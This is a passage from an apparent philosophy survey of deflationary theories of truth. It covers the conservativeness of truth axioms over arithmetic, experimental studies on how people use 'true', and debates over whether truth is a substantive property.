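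The boundary also separates two halves of a law about "or" sentences with any finite number of parts. The theory stays conservative if we add that such a sentence is true when one of its parts is true, but it proves Con if we add that a true "or" sentence has at least one true part. This is surprising because the compositional axioms already cover "or" sentences with two parts, but we need induction to extend them to any number of parts. Without induction, the axioms hold in some structures that contain elements beyond the ordinary numbers. Some of these elements count as codes of "sentences" with more parts than any ordinary number, and "0 ≠ 0 or 0 ≠ 0 or 0 ≠ 0 …" can be true in such a structure although none of its parts is.

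Results about arithmetic do not always carry over to other base theories. *Tarskian truth theories over set theory* (2026) reports that compositional axioms are conservative over the standard set theory ZF even if we extend ZF's axioms of *separation* to formulas containing "true". Separation lets us form the set of all members of a given set that have some property. We can therefore use induction for "true" on the whole numbers, because we can form the set of numbers that have the relevant property. So the theory can prove line 3 of the consistency proof. But it can't prove that all of ZF's infinitely many axioms are true, because it would then prove that ZF is consistent and would not be conservative.

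### Where does the new strength come from?

Field replied to Shapiro in 1999 that the consistency proof depends on induction, which is part of our conception of numbers, not of truth. We reach every number by starting from 0 and repeatedly adding 1, so we should accept induction for any property of numbers we come to understand. The word "true" lets us express more such properties, and so formulate a stronger arithmetic, but other new words can do that too. Field thinks deflationists have to say, at most, that the principles that come from the nature of truth are conservative.

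Heck finds this misleading. The typed T-sentences also give us a word for a property that the language of arithmetic can't express, since Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out the codes of exactly the true sentences. Yet extending induction to that word lets us prove nothing new, so the compositional axioms must contribute something too. Heck also shows that they strengthen some theories even without new induction axioms. If we add them to a suitable base theory with finitely many axioms, we can't translate the resulting theory back into the base theory so that its axioms become theorems.

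The positive T-sentences count against Heck's conclusion that the compositional axioms are responsible for non-conservativeness. They include no compositional axioms, yet with induction for "true" they prove the same arithmetical sentences as a strong compositional theory. This is because positive sentences may refer to themselves, which lets us construct a predicate that obeys the compositional laws for arithmetic. Brocci and Leigh (2026), in *Minimising disquotational truth*, get still more from positive T-sentences by allowing certain circular proofs, under conditions that prevent mistakes. Their theory is as strong as one in which we can define a set as the smallest that satisfies certain rules. So a deflationist can't guarantee a conservative theory by accepting only T-sentences.

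Brocci and Leigh also follow McGee in treating this strength as an advantage. On this view, "true" helps mathematicians prove things they couldn't prove before, and we should test the truth axioms for innocence before adding the new induction axioms. The test is stricter than conservativeness, since we must be able to interpret "true" in any structure that satisfies Peano arithmetic without changing anything else in it. Positive T-sentences pass. Lachlan proved in 1981 that some of these structures cannot be given a truth predicate that obeys the compositional axioms, so those axioms fail the test even though they are conservative.

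Daniel Waxman argued in 2017 that deflationists can keep truth conservative on either of two conceptions of arithmetic. On the first, arithmetic is about one structure, the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every arithmetical sentence that holds in that structure, including Con, already follows from our conception of it, even if we can't derive it from the axioms, so truth adds no new arithmetical consequences. On the second, arithmetic consists only of what follows from Peano's axioms. Someone with this view has no reason to accept induction for "true", and without it the compositional axioms are conservative.

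Julien Murzi and Lorenzo Rossi replied in 2018 that neither option works. The first relies on the notion of what holds in a structure, which seems to be a kind of truth that the schema does not explain. The second undermines itself. Asked why they don't accept Con, these deflationists will answer that Peano's axioms don't prove it. But inconsistent axioms prove everything, so if Peano's axioms don't prove Con, they are consistent, and Con is the claim that they are consistent. (Murzi and Rossi use Gödel's original unprovable sentence, but the point is easier to see with Con.) The deflationists could refuse to give a reason, but then they couldn't defend their preference for the weaker theory. Murzi and Rossi conclude that deflationists should not have promised a conservative theory.

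Picollo and Schindler, in *Is Deflationism Compatible With Compositional and Tarskian Truth Theories?*, explain why deflationists need not promise a theory of truth that proves nothing new about arithmetic. They think "true" serves to imitate generalisation over sentences and predicates in a language that can generalise only over things. For example, instead of "Seven has every property that five has", we can say that every formula true of five is true of seven. If this is what "true" is for, adding it to arithmetic should have much the same effect as adding generalisations over properties of numbers. Logicians have found that compositional truth with full induction does have this effect. It proves exactly the same arithmetical sentences as ACA, a theory that adds sets of numbers to arithmetic and has a set for every property that we can define without generalising over sets. ACA also proves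 that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and nobody infers from this that the words "every property" stand for something with a hidden nature.

This is the best of the replies because it predicts the extra strength instead of explaining it away. It also fits the consistency proof, in which "true" sums up infinitely many claims, such as that if a proof contains the line "2 + 2 = 4", then 2 + 2 = 4. Critics can still question how closely generalising with "true" resembles generalising over properties. Brocci and Leigh cite an argument by Carlo Nicolai that theories of the two kinds are never fully equivalent, even when they prove the same things about numbers. But Nicolai also opposes the conservativeness argument, holding in *Fix, Express, Quantify* that conservativeness is too narrow an account of what it is for truth to explain nothing, and that deflationism does not require it.

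The generalisation problem is harder for Horwich than the conservativeness argument is. He agrees that the law about conjunctions is correct, but leaves it out of his axioms because he wants the schema to explain it. Picollo and Schindler think this is reasonable in a theory that describes how people use the word "true". A theory that specifies which inferences with "true" are valid has a different purpose, and may include whatever laws the word needs to serve its function, just as a system of logic includes rules for "and". Deflationists who take this approach can accept compositional axioms without claiming that truth has a nature, but they can no longer say that the instances of the schema are the only basic principles about truth.

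## Whether deflationism describes only the word "true"

A realist about truth can accept a deflationist's complete account of which inferences with "true" are valid and still object that it is a theory of a word, when philosophers wanted to know what truth is. Deflationists are open to this objection because they hold that once we have described the role of the word or the concept, nothing significant is left to say about truth.

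The charge builds on the point that we can describe how people use "water" without mentioning hydrogen or oxygen. The realist argues:

1. A complete account of how people use "water" does not tell us what water is.
2. "True" is like "water" in this respect.
3. So a complete account of how people use "true" does not tell us what truth is.

Deflationists can accept line 1 but not line 2. The way people use "water" suggests that there is something to discover. They apply the word to whatever kind of stuff is in the rivers, and would stop applying it to a clear liquid that turned out to be something else. By contrast, once we know that we can infer an "and" sentence from its two parts, and each part from the whole, nobody thinks we still have to find out what *and* is. Realists class "true" with "water" and deflationists class it with "and", and both need a reason for doing so.

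### Talking about snow

Disquotationalists reply that the charge overlooks what people do with the word. On Quine's account, anyone who calls "Snow is white" true is calling snow white, which is a claim about snow and not about language. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge, in *Deflationism as Alethic Fictionalism via a SPIF Account of Truth-Talk*, make a similar point with "That crabapples are edible is true". By the equivalence schema, this holds if and only if crabapples are edible, which is a condition on crabapples and not on any proposition. They conclude that "is true" only looks like a description. On their account, we talk as if there were a property of truth, much as children making mud pies talk as if they were baking, because this helps us say complicated things about the rest of the world, and it does so equally well whether or not the property exists.

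This answers a crude version of the charge, on which anyone who calls a witness's statement true is only talking about the witness's words. But the realist's complaint was about the deflationist's theory, not the remarks it explains. The remark that "Snow is white" is true may well be about snow, but the theory that explains how the remark works is still about the word "true". Armour-Garb and Woodbridge accept this. They regard deflationism as a way of analysing "truth-talk", and say that this already shifts attention away from any property of truth.

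Their argument about crabapples is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a map shows a bridge beside the station. The map is accurate on this point if and only if there is a bridge beside the station. That condition requires nothing of the map, yet accuracy is a relation between a map and a place. The condition can leave out the map because we have already said what the map shows. Similarly, the words "that crabapples are edible" already specify what the proposition represents, so a correspondence theorist would also expect the rest of the condition to be about crabapples.

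### If "white" had meant green

Quoting a sentence, unlike naming a proposition, does not fix what the sentence represents. If English speakers had used "white" to mean green, "Snow is white" would have been false even though snow was still white. If snow had also been green, the sentence would have been true. Its truth therefore depends on both the colour of snow and the meaning of the words.

If calling the sentence true were only a way of calling snow white, the sentence would be true in every situation where snow is white. In the example, snow is white but the sentence is not true. The T-sentence leaves out whatever connects the word "white" with a colour, and a realist may say that a theory of truth should explain this connection.

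Frank Jackson, Graham Oppy and Michael Smith turned this into a dilemma in *Minimalism and truth aptness* (1994). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with a version of the schema that has no quotation marks: snow is white is true if and only if snow is white. If the first three words refer to a sentence, and the claim is supposed to hold necessarily, it is false, because "white" could have meant green. If they refer to a proposition, the claim is trivial, because the proposition that snow is white is by definition the one that is true if and only if snow is white. So deflationism seems to be either false or trivial. (The three philosophers were neutral on whether truth itself is minimal. Their own thesis was that there is more than a minimal account to give of what makes a sentence capable of being true or false.)

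A deflationist can reply in three ways. The simplest is to choose propositions and accept that the doctrine is then trivial, since it is at least true. But correspondence theorists accept trivial truths too, so they and deflationists can't be disagreeing about this one.

Another reply is that the triviality comes from the concept of a proposition rather than the concept of truth. Even if we define the proposition that snow is white as the one that is true if and only if snow is white, we can still ask whether its truth is a substantive property. This reply is correct, but it means the schema for propositions does not decide between deflationism and inflationism. Defining propositions this way also makes it awkward to explain truth through the schema, because the definition already uses the concept of truth.

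Field replies by applying the schema to sentences as the speaker understands them. Suppose we ask an English speaker whether "Snow is white", as she now understands it, would have been true if people had used "white" to mean green. She should say yes, because snow would still have been white. The schema then holds in every situation, and we don't need to define anything as whatever is true if and only if snow is white.

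Field then needs another way to explain why we ordinarily judge that the sentence would have been false. He can say that we would translate the sentence, as those people used it, as our "Snow is green", and that snow would not have been green. This explains the judgement, but it relies on an account of what makes the translation right. If Field can give one without using the concept of truth, as he hopes to, he can use that theory of meaning to answer the realist's question about what connects words with the world, though his theory of truth will still not explain the connection.

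### Asking people how they use the word

If deflationism describes the word "true", we can check it against what people say. Someone who follows the equivalence schema and knows that Jill is not at the party should not call the claim "Jill is at the party" true. Philosophers have mostly trusted their own sense of such cases, including those who follow Wittgenstein's advice to describe how people use the word.

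In the 1930s, the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss began interviewing people without philosophical training, about 300 in all, with questions such as what all true things have in common. Reuter and Brun (2022) report in *Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth* that the answers varied greatly and no single notion of truth dominated. They object to the method because people who use a word without difficulty often can't explain what it means and may make something up. Næss's results are still in dispute, and Asay challenges Robert Barnard and Joseph Ulatowski's interpretation of them.

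In 2013 Barnard and Ulatowski published an experiment with participants they recruited online. One group read that Anna had done a calculation and discovered that 30 + 55 = 85. Another read that Bruno had painted his house the colour of a clear summer sky and claimed that it was blue. Both groups then rated the statement "If a claim reports how the world is, then it is true" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 2.81 after Anna's story and 3.63 after Bruno's. This suggests that people find correspondence more natural for houses than for sums. But the participants were rating a philosophical generalisation, and someone could doubt that arithmetic reports "how the world is" without doubting that Anna's result is true.

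Reuter and Brun asked about particular statements instead. In one story, Robert says that Jill is at a party because she told him she would go, but she has changed her plans. In another, Maria says that she has a 1990 Rolex in her safe, not knowing that a burglar has taken it. Each of 91 participants read one story and judged whether the answer was true or false, or said that they were not sure. Although both statements are false by the schema, 59.6% called Robert's answer true and 56.8% called Maria's answer true. In a follow-up with 100 people, the question stated explicitly what Robert or Maria had said. This time, 23 people called Robert's answer true and 24 called it false, while 32 called Maria's answer true and 16 called it false.

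Reuter and Brun also reversed the stories, so that the statements fitted the facts but not what the speakers had learned. Robert forgets that Jill told him she would not go to the party, says that she is there, and is right. Maria forgets that she bought the watch and says that it is not in her safe, which is correct because the burglar has taken it. Half of the 94 participants read about Robert and half about Maria. In the first group, 65.2% called Robert's answer true, but in the second only 35.4% called Maria's true. They concluded that "true" is probably ambiguous and can mean either that a statement corresponds to reality or that it coheres with what the speaker believes.

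Some participants may have been judging whether Maria was honest, not whether her answer was true. To test this, Reuter and Brun gave the original story about the watch to another 137 people. In the group asked only about truth, 71.1% called Maria's answer true. A second group first said whether she had answered to the best of her knowledge, and 51.1% then called her answer true. A third group was asked whether her answer was "correct", and 44.7% said yes. So honesty may explain some of the earlier responses, but about half of the second group still called the answer true after a separate question had let them credit Maria's honesty.

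### Three languages and six questions

These experiments did not show whether different people use "true" differently or the same person uses it in two ways. Reuter, in *The Ambiguity of ‘True’ in English, German, and Chinese*, therefore gave each participant two stories. One was about the party, with Maria and her friend Tom in place of Robert and Jill. In the other, Jennifer gives the wrong chemical formula for sugar because her father told her it was right.

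| Language (participants) | Called the answer about the party true | Called the answer about sugar true | Called only the answer about the party true |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (79) | 46.8% | 12.7% | 36.7% |
| German (80) | 51.3% | 12.5% | 42.5% |
| Mandarin (79) | 72.2% | 30.4% | 46.8% |

In each language, more than a third of the participants treated the two false answers differently. The pattern is not limited to English, though all the Mandarin speakers lived outside China and the word for "true" in their version was one of several possible translations. The stories differ in subject, but Tom is also a better authority on his own plans than Jennifer's father is on sugar, and Reuter acknowledges that this may have affected the answers.

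Reuter takes the results to show that "It is true that Tom is at the party" has two readings. But the participants judged *Maria's answer*, and the wording turns out to matter a great deal. Ricciardi and Reuter, in *Truth and Perspective*, told English speakers either the story about the party or a similar one about a man who is supposed to be in Boston. All 435 people in the analysis had correctly said that the absent man was not where the speaker said he was. Each answered one of six questions about truth:

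| Question | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Did Maria speak in a true way about the subject matter? | 90.5% |
| Has Maria said the truth? | 73.9% |
| Is Maria's answer true? | 40.6% |
| Is it true what Maria said? | 40.3% |
| Is the statement enclosed within quotation marks true? | 16.9% |
| Is it true that Tom is at the party? | 3.0% |

When the question was only about Tom, almost everyone answered as the schema predicts. This doesn't favor deflationism over the correspondence theory, which predicts the same answer because no fact corresponds to Tom's being at the party. Reuter and Brun counted every "false" in their first experiment as a sign that the participant understood truth as correspondence, but the participant could equally have been following the schema.

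The 40% who said that Maria's answer was true are a bigger problem for deflationists. Deflationists think we have the word "true" for sentences like "What Maria said is true", which let us endorse a claim without repeating it. These participants knew what Maria had said and that Tom was not at the party, so they can't have been endorsing her claim.

Ricciardi and Reuter consider four explanations:

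- "True" is ambiguous, as Reuter and Brun proposed.
- "True" always means true relative to someone's information, and the participants chose Maria's.
- "True" means corresponding to reality, but some participants added "as far as she knew" for the occasion.
- Some participants confused "true" with "truthful".

Of the people who answered yes, 76% reported taking the speaker's perspective, compared with 16% of those who answered no. They also rated the speaker's honesty as more important to their answer. Both findings fit all four explanations. If either of the last two is right, these results are no problem for deflationism. But if "true" is ambiguous or always relative to someone's information, the schema describes only part of how English speakers use the word.

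### What a survey can show

Even a clear pattern of answers may reflect more than what people mean by "true". Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Theories of Truth*, distinguish judging that a statement is true from deciding to assert that it is true. They cite an experiment in which people knew exactly how accurate a statement was but reached opposite judgements about it depending on whether its source was trying to inform or deceive. Perhaps the participants did not want to lend credibility to a liar, in which case their answers reflect what they were willing to endorse and are only indirect evidence of how they understand truth. To draw a conclusion about the concept of truth, we need to separate its influence on the answers from that of manners, loyalty and sympathy with the speaker.

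Deflationists who argue from the English word "true" to truth in general assume that other languages have words that work the same way. Reuter reports that 38 languages in one database have a single word for both "true" and "certain". A word that meant only "certain" would not obey the schema, since it may have rained on a field ten thousand years ago without anyone being certain that it did. Speakers of these languages may still distinguish truth from certainty by context, as English speakers distinguish the two meanings of "bank", but the deflationists' assumption would still need to be checked.

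Surveys provide no direct evidence about the property of truth. A questionnaire on how people use the word "water" would not have revealed water's chemical composition, and if most people called Maria's answer true, it would not follow that truth consists in coherence with a speaker's beliefs. Oktar and colleagues likewise distinguish how people think about truth from how they ought to define it. The surveys matter more to deflationists than to their opponents, because deflationists argue from how the word works to the conclusion that truth has no nature.

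### From the word to the property

Suppose every such study supported the deflationist, and people everywhere used their words for "true" exactly as the schema describes. There would still be a gap in this argument:

1. The word "true" works as the equivalence schema describes.
2. So there is nothing more to find out about truth.

We could use a similar schema to teach someone how to apply the word "accurate" to maps. A map that shows a bridge beside the station is accurate on that point if and only if there is a bridge beside the station, and so on for churches, rivers and other features. A person could follow this rule faultlessly without thinking about scale or projection, which connect marks on paper with places on the ground. The rule would be a complete guide to using the word, but there would be more to learn about accuracy.

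To get from line 1 to line 2, the deflationist has to add a premise that rules out a hidden nature for truth. The premise might be that a nature of truth would have to explain something, and there is nothing for it to explain. Or it might be that we should expect a hidden nature only where a word's use points to one, as with "water". Either premise goes beyond describing how people use "true". O'Leary-Hawthorne and Oppy, in *Minimalism And Truth*, distinguish six main varieties of minimalism and complain that philosophers have failed to keep them apart. A philosopher who asserts only line 1 has a much more modest view than one who also asserts line 2, and a correspondence theorist could accept line 1.

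## Whether denying truth a nature is a substantive claim

Deflationists who go beyond describing the word "true" usually add that truth is not a substantive property. That claim can be false only if "substantive" has a definite meaning, and philosophers have given it several. Wyatt (2015), in *The Many (Yet Few) Faces of Deflationism*, complains that deflationists and their critics conflate these meanings or wrongly assume that one claim implies another.

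### No property, or one with nothing to discover

Ramsey, Quine and the prosententialists deny that there is any property of truth. "True" works like "metal" in arguments, so they are wrong if every word that works this way stands for a property. If only some of these words do, we need to know what the others, including "true", lack. Denying that there is a property of truth is also not enough to make someone a deflationist. Wyatt (2014) argues in *Pluralism and the Absence of Truth* that truth does not exist but that there are many truth-like properties, which are complex and explain a great deal.

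When Horwich says that the property of truth is not substantive, he means that there is no account of what being true consists in, like the account that being water consists in being H₂O. Wyatt points out that Horwich's own theory seems to supply one. It implies that being true consists in having the property that the proposition that snow is white has if and only if snow is white, the proposition that seven is prime has if and only if seven is prime, and so on. This is harmless, because anyone who has the concept of truth could work it out from the schema. So Wyatt thinks Horwich should deny only that truth has an *opaque* constitution, one that we can't learn just by reflecting on the concept. Water's constitution is opaque because chemists had to discover it.

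Michael Lynch attributes a different view to deflationists, that anyone who grasps the concept of truth knows every essential fact about it. Horwich has to reject this view because his theory has an axiom for every proposition, including those about the continuum hypothesis, and most people who understand "true" have never heard of the hypothesis.

The claim that truth has no opaque constitution could be false, but it is partly about how we think of truth. Somebody who knew the liquid in rivers only by the name "H₂O" would find its composition obvious. Similarly, suppose a correspondence theorist thinks that everyone who has the concept of truth already knows that truths correspond to facts. Truth would then have no opaque constitution, and the theorist would count as a deflationist.

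To exclude that theorist, deflationists can add that we never have to appeal to the nature of truth to explain a fact. A single fact that required this would refute them, so they work hard to explain Mary's arrival at the party in other terms. Wyatt regards this claim about explanation and the denial of an opaque constitution as the core of deflationism about the property. Neither implies the other, so a philosopher can be a deflationist in one respect but not the other.

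### Logical, abundant or ungroundable

Field and Horwich have also called truth a "logical" property. Wyatt finds that deflationists rarely say what makes a property logical, so he tries a well-known test of Tarski's. On this test, a property is logical if swapping things in the world with one another can never put something that lacks the property in the place of something that has it. Being identical to itself passes, because everything is identical to itself. Being blue fails, because we could swap a blue sweater with a green one. Truth also fails, because we could swap the proposition that snow is white with the proposition that coal is white.

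The claim that truth is logical in Tarski's sense is therefore refutable, and in fact false. This follows from Horwich's own axioms together with the colours of snow and coal. A deflationist may mean only that the word "true" helps us to generalise, as "every" does, which may be right but is a claim about the word rather than about truth itself.

Another proposal relies on David Lewis's distinction between *abundant* and *sparse* properties. Any collection of things, however arbitrary, shares an abundant property. For example, Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Grue things need not resemble one another. Sparse properties, such as being gold, make things alike and help explain what they do. Lewis thought the difference was one of degree.

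Asay argues in *Against Truth* that truth is at best an abundant property. He recognises three reasons for counting a property as sparse: it accounts for resemblances, it has effects, or we need it to make statements true. He thinks none of them applies to truth. "Snow is white" and "There are no hobbits" seem to resemble each other only in being true. Truth does not appear in any law of physics. And the whiteness of snow is enough to make "Snow is white" true, so we don't need a property of truth to do so.

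Douglas Edwards agrees that this is the right question but gives the opposite answer, since he thinks truths form a genuine kind. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his marks of a substantive property are genuine similarity among the things that have it and a legitimate role in explanation. Crispin Wright, in *Deflating inflationism*, argues that neither of Edwards's two main arguments against deflationism fully succeeds.

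Wyatt doubts that the dispute is about abundance. On one measure, which Edwards takes from Lewis, a property is more abundant the longer its definition in terms of the basic properties of physics. Correspondence with a fact would need a very long definition, so a correspondence theorist might also have to call truth abundant. The other measures concern resemblance and causal power, and Wyatt thinks the claim that truth explains nothing already covers those.

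An example from Edwards shows that a property can be substantive in one of these senses but not in another. Two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, both count as jade. Chemists had to discover that being jade consists in being one or the other, but the two minerals have so little in common that being jade is a rather abundant property. Suppose truth is similar, and consists in correspondence for claims about snow and in superassertibility for claims about cruelty. Horwich would then be wrong, because there would be something to discover about what truth consists in. But Asay might still be right, because the truths would not form a natural kind.

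Edwards thinks it would be odd to call such a property substantive. Wyatt replies that "substantive" is a technical term deflationists use to oppose the search for truth's essence. For that purpose, he seems right to care more about whether truth has an essence than about whether all truths resemble one another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a further option, that truth is *ungroundable*. Being iron is grounded in other properties, presumably those of the particles in iron atoms. Being a lepton (a type of fundamental particle, such as an electron) is not grounded in anything, but it could have been if the world had been different. A deflationist might say that being true could not have been grounded in any other property. This is a bold claim, because even a possible grounding would refute it. The deflationist can still say that the proposition that snow is white is true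 because snow is white, since this explains why one particular proposition is true without grounding truth in general in another property.

### Boghossian's argument

Paul Boghossian argued in "The Status of Content" (1990) that a deflationist who denies that truth is a property undermines the denial by making it. His target is the claim that the predicate "true" does not refer to a property. As Bar-On and Simmons present it, the argument has four steps:

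1. "Refers" has a thin and a robust sense. In the thin sense, a word refers to a property if it has the grammar of a predicate and a role in the language. In the robust sense, reference is an objective relation between a word and something independent of language.
2. "True" has the grammar of a predicate and a role in the language, so in the thin sense it does refer to a property. The deflationist must therefore be using "refers" in the robust sense.
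3. It is a platitude that "x is P" is true if and only if the thing "x" refers to has the property "P" refers to.
4. So if reference is robust, truth is robust too.

Boghossian concludes that the denial "can succeed only if it fails".

The argument does not apply directly to Horwich, who agrees that "true" stands for a property. Bar-On and Simmons add that the leading deflationist accounts of "true" don't mention reference, so deflationists can word their denial differently. *Truth, Disquotation, and Deflationism* (1994) suggests one way, which is to say that the only important use of "true" is to express generalisations that we could not express otherwise.

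Devitt (1990) gives a more general reply in *Transcendentalism about Content*. People who don't believe in witches can say that there are no witches without deciding whether there is a property of being a witch, or whether "witch" refers to it. A deflationist can similarly say that nothing is *robustly* true, meaning that no sentence has a kind of truth that helps to explain thought and language. Using the phrase "robustly true" doesn't commit them to robust truth, just as using the word "God" doesn't commit an atheist to God. Devitt thinks the evidence strongly favours explaining meaning through truth and reference, but he regards this as an empirical question, so neither side can win by arguing that the other contradicts itself.

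His reply exposes a weakness in step 4. To deny that "true" refers robustly, a deflationist has to understand robust reference, but doesn't have to believe that any word refers that way. Boghossian's argument has more force against someone who says that "metal" refers robustly and "true" does not. By the platitude, "This spoon is metal" is then true if and only if the spoon has the property that "metal" robustly refers to, which sounds much like a correspondence theory. The deflationist can still accept this equivalence but deny that it explains what truth consists in. A deflationist who instead says that no predicate refers robustly is no longer saying anything special about "true".

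Boghossian's larger aim was to refute philosophers who deny that sentences have truth conditions. Miraglia (1995), in *A Note on Truth, Deflationism and Irrealism*, reconstructs that argument as a conflict between two of their claims. The first is that "has a truth condition" refers to no property. Boghossian infers that "true" refers to no property either, since a sentence's truth value depends on its truth condition and the facts. The second is that sentences *about* truth conditions have no truth conditions. But if "true" refers to no property, he argues, any meaningful declarative sentence trivially has a truth condition. "Snow is white", for example, has the condition that snow is white.

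Devitt answers that these philosophers want to replace the whole practice of explaining meaning through truth, so they would state both claims in terms of the replacement. He adds that they have not yet produced one. Miraglia stresses that a disquotationalist can regard the truth of "Snow is white" as just as factual as the colour of snow, without conceding that "true" refers to a property. Most deflationists about truth can stay out of this dispute, since they can accept truth conditions in the trivial sense.

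### Creeping minimalism

A. J. Ayer combined deflationism about truth with the view that moral statements only express feelings. He said that calling a statement true is just asserting it, and also that moral statements are neither true nor false. But anyone who is prepared to say that stealing is wrong must then be prepared to say that this is true, so Devitt concludes that Ayer's denial was a mistake. Blackburn and other expressivists, who share Ayer's approach to ethics, avoided the mistake by calling some moral sentences true in the deflationist's sense. They could then treat other words in the same way:

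- It is a fact that cruelty is wrong if and only if cruelty is wrong.
- Cruelty has the property of being wrong if and only if cruelty is wrong.
- Someone who says that cruelty is wrong represents cruelty as being wrong.

In 2004 James Dreier called this the problem of *creeping minimalism*. An expressivist who disapproves of cruelty can now say that its wrongness is a fact, that people believe in this fact, and that their beliefs represent it correctly. A moral realist says the same. They still seem to disagree, but they can no longer state their disagreement in these terms.

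Deflationism about truth can become hard to distinguish from the correspondence theory in the same way. Ramsey, whom Miraglia quotes, was willing to say that a proposition is true if a corresponding fact exists. He called this a periphrasis, because saying that the fact exists only restates the proposition. So a deflationist can agree that truths correspond to facts. If the deflationist adds that truth is not a *real* property, a correspondence theorist can ask what "real" means. If "real" is deflated too, so that being F is a real property whenever some things are F, then truth is a real property because some things are true, and the deflationist's denial is false.

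Dreier's own solution was to distinguish realists from expressivists by how they explain what it is to have a moral belief. According to *Metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism*, realists mention moral facts and properties in this explanation, whereas expressivists mention attitudes that resemble desires. Suppose Ann believes that cruelty is wrong. A realist would explain what this belief is partly through some relation between her thoughts and wrongness. An expressivist would describe how she is disposed to disapprove of cruel acts and avoid them. Both can also say that cruelty really is wrong.

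Error theorists are a problem for this proposal. Mackie denied that there are moral facts or properties, so he could hardly use them to explain Ann's belief, but he was not an expressivist. Adding that expressivists explain moral beliefs without using the ideas of truth and representation might separate them from Mackie, but it would threaten to make Horwich an expressivist even about snow, because he explains the meaning of *every* sentence without using the idea of truth. Simpson (2017), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, thinks Dreier's proposal is almost correct and tries to improve it.

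A more radical objection is that a thorough minimalist will deflate "explains" as well, but this is harder than deflating "fact". The schema for "fact" lets us replace "It is a fact that it rained" with "It rained", but no similar schema lets us drop "because" from "The road is wet because it rained". Someone could still hold that an explanation is whatever satisfies our curiosity, but then the claim that truth explains nothing would be about our curiosity and not about truth.

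For truth, then, looking at explanations distinguishes inflationists from deflationists fairly well. The two sides can agree on every sentence about properties, facts and correspondence and still disagree about whether the nature of truth explains anything.

### Moore's simple property

Around 1900, when Moore and Russell identified true propositions with facts, they also thought that truth was a simple, unanalysable property. In 1904 Russell compared true and false propositions to red and white roses. This view, *primitivism*, is surprisingly close to Horwich's, since both imply that nobody will ever find out what truth consists in.

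The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies primitivism, the view that truth cannot be analysed, as inflationary. Edwards objects that if deflationism were just the denial that truth has a constitution, Moore, a primitivist, would count as a deflationist. Wyatt accepts that Moore was one to some degree. If truth has no analysis, looking for one is a waste of time, whether Moore or Horwich is right about the rest. Wyatt thinks a primitivist can still resist deflationism by holding that truth explains things.

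Donald Davidson took truth to be too basic to define and used it to explain meaning. But Asay points out that a primitive *concept* may explain a great deal even if no sparse property corresponds to it. Davidson's use of truth therefore does not show that we need the simple property Moore believed in.

Such a property would also create a problem that deflationists don't have. Suppose Phil is six feet tall. On the primitivist view, Phil has a certain height and the proposition that he is six feet tall has a certain simple quality. Conditions on such different things should normally be able to hold separately. Asay argues that the primitivist therefore faces a dilemma. If the conditions can hold separately, Phil could be five feet tall while the proposition that he is six feet tall was true, which contradicts the equivalence schema. If they can't, the primitivist has to accept an unexplained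 necessary connection between them, and another for every other truth. Deflationists also accept the schema, but they don't say that it connects Phil's height with an additional quality.

Asay also uses the dilemma against correspondence theorists, but less successfully. If being true is a relation to Phil's being six feet tall, it is clear why the proposition is true only when Phil is that height. Asay replies that Phil's height is then enough to make the proposition true, and that the relation is unnecessary. He may be right that we don't need the relation for this, but inflationists also want it to explain such things as successful action.

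A primitivist might concede that the simple property of truth explains nothing. Moore thought yellow was simple too, but we can recognise yellow by looking at it. We have no comparable way of recognising that a proposition is true, apart from finding out whether snow is white, whether seven is prime and so on. This primitivist seems to believe nothing that Horwich does not, except that truth has a nature we can't describe. Unless the property explains something, the difference between "no nature" and "a nature about which nothing can be said" seems only verbal.

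Other philosophers think the schema itself specifies the nature of truth. *Truth and Other Self-Effacing Properties* discusses Colin McGinn's view that truth is a robust property even though the schema defines it. Yaqub (2008), in *Two types of deflationism*, defends deflationism about the concept but argues that, together with bivalence, it leads to a non-deflationary account of the property. He holds that all the T-sentences together, read as definitions, describe the nature of truth. Deflationists could agree, since they say that the schema exhausts truth, but they would then be committed to truth having an essence and would be offering a rival theory of it. They would do better to say that what the schema specifies, whether or not we call it a nature, explains nothing beyond what the schema explains.

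### Claims and advice

Some deflationists may not be making a claim about the property of truth. According to Wyatt, Crispin Wright thinks that deflationism, as its supporters usually present it, is a "tendency" rather than a particular position. Someone with this tendency might, like Wittgenstein, just advise philosophers to study how people use "true" and stop looking for the essence of truth. No theory of truth could show that this advice is false, because advice is neither true nor false.

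Advice not to look for the nature of truth is bad if truth, like water, has a nature to discover. Anyone who gives this advice therefore needs a reason to think truth has none, and that reason will be a claim that could be false.

A deflationist's claim can be modest and still be substantive. In 2010 Matti Eklund used the name *rejectionism* for the view that truth has no useful explanatory role, which he distinguished from the view that the schema fully captures what truth is. Rejectionism could be right even if nobody ever finds a satisfactory version of the schema, but one good explanation that needed truth would refute it, just as an opaque account of truth's constitution would refute Horwich. The proposal that "true" has only one important use could also be refuted, for example by a proof that we can't explain assertion without it.

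Calling truth a "logical" property is not a substantive claim unless "logical" is defined. Deflationists who also deflate "property", "nature" and "explains" make no substantive claim either, because they can accept every sentence that a correspondence theorist accepts. They can then only advise against looking for truth's nature.
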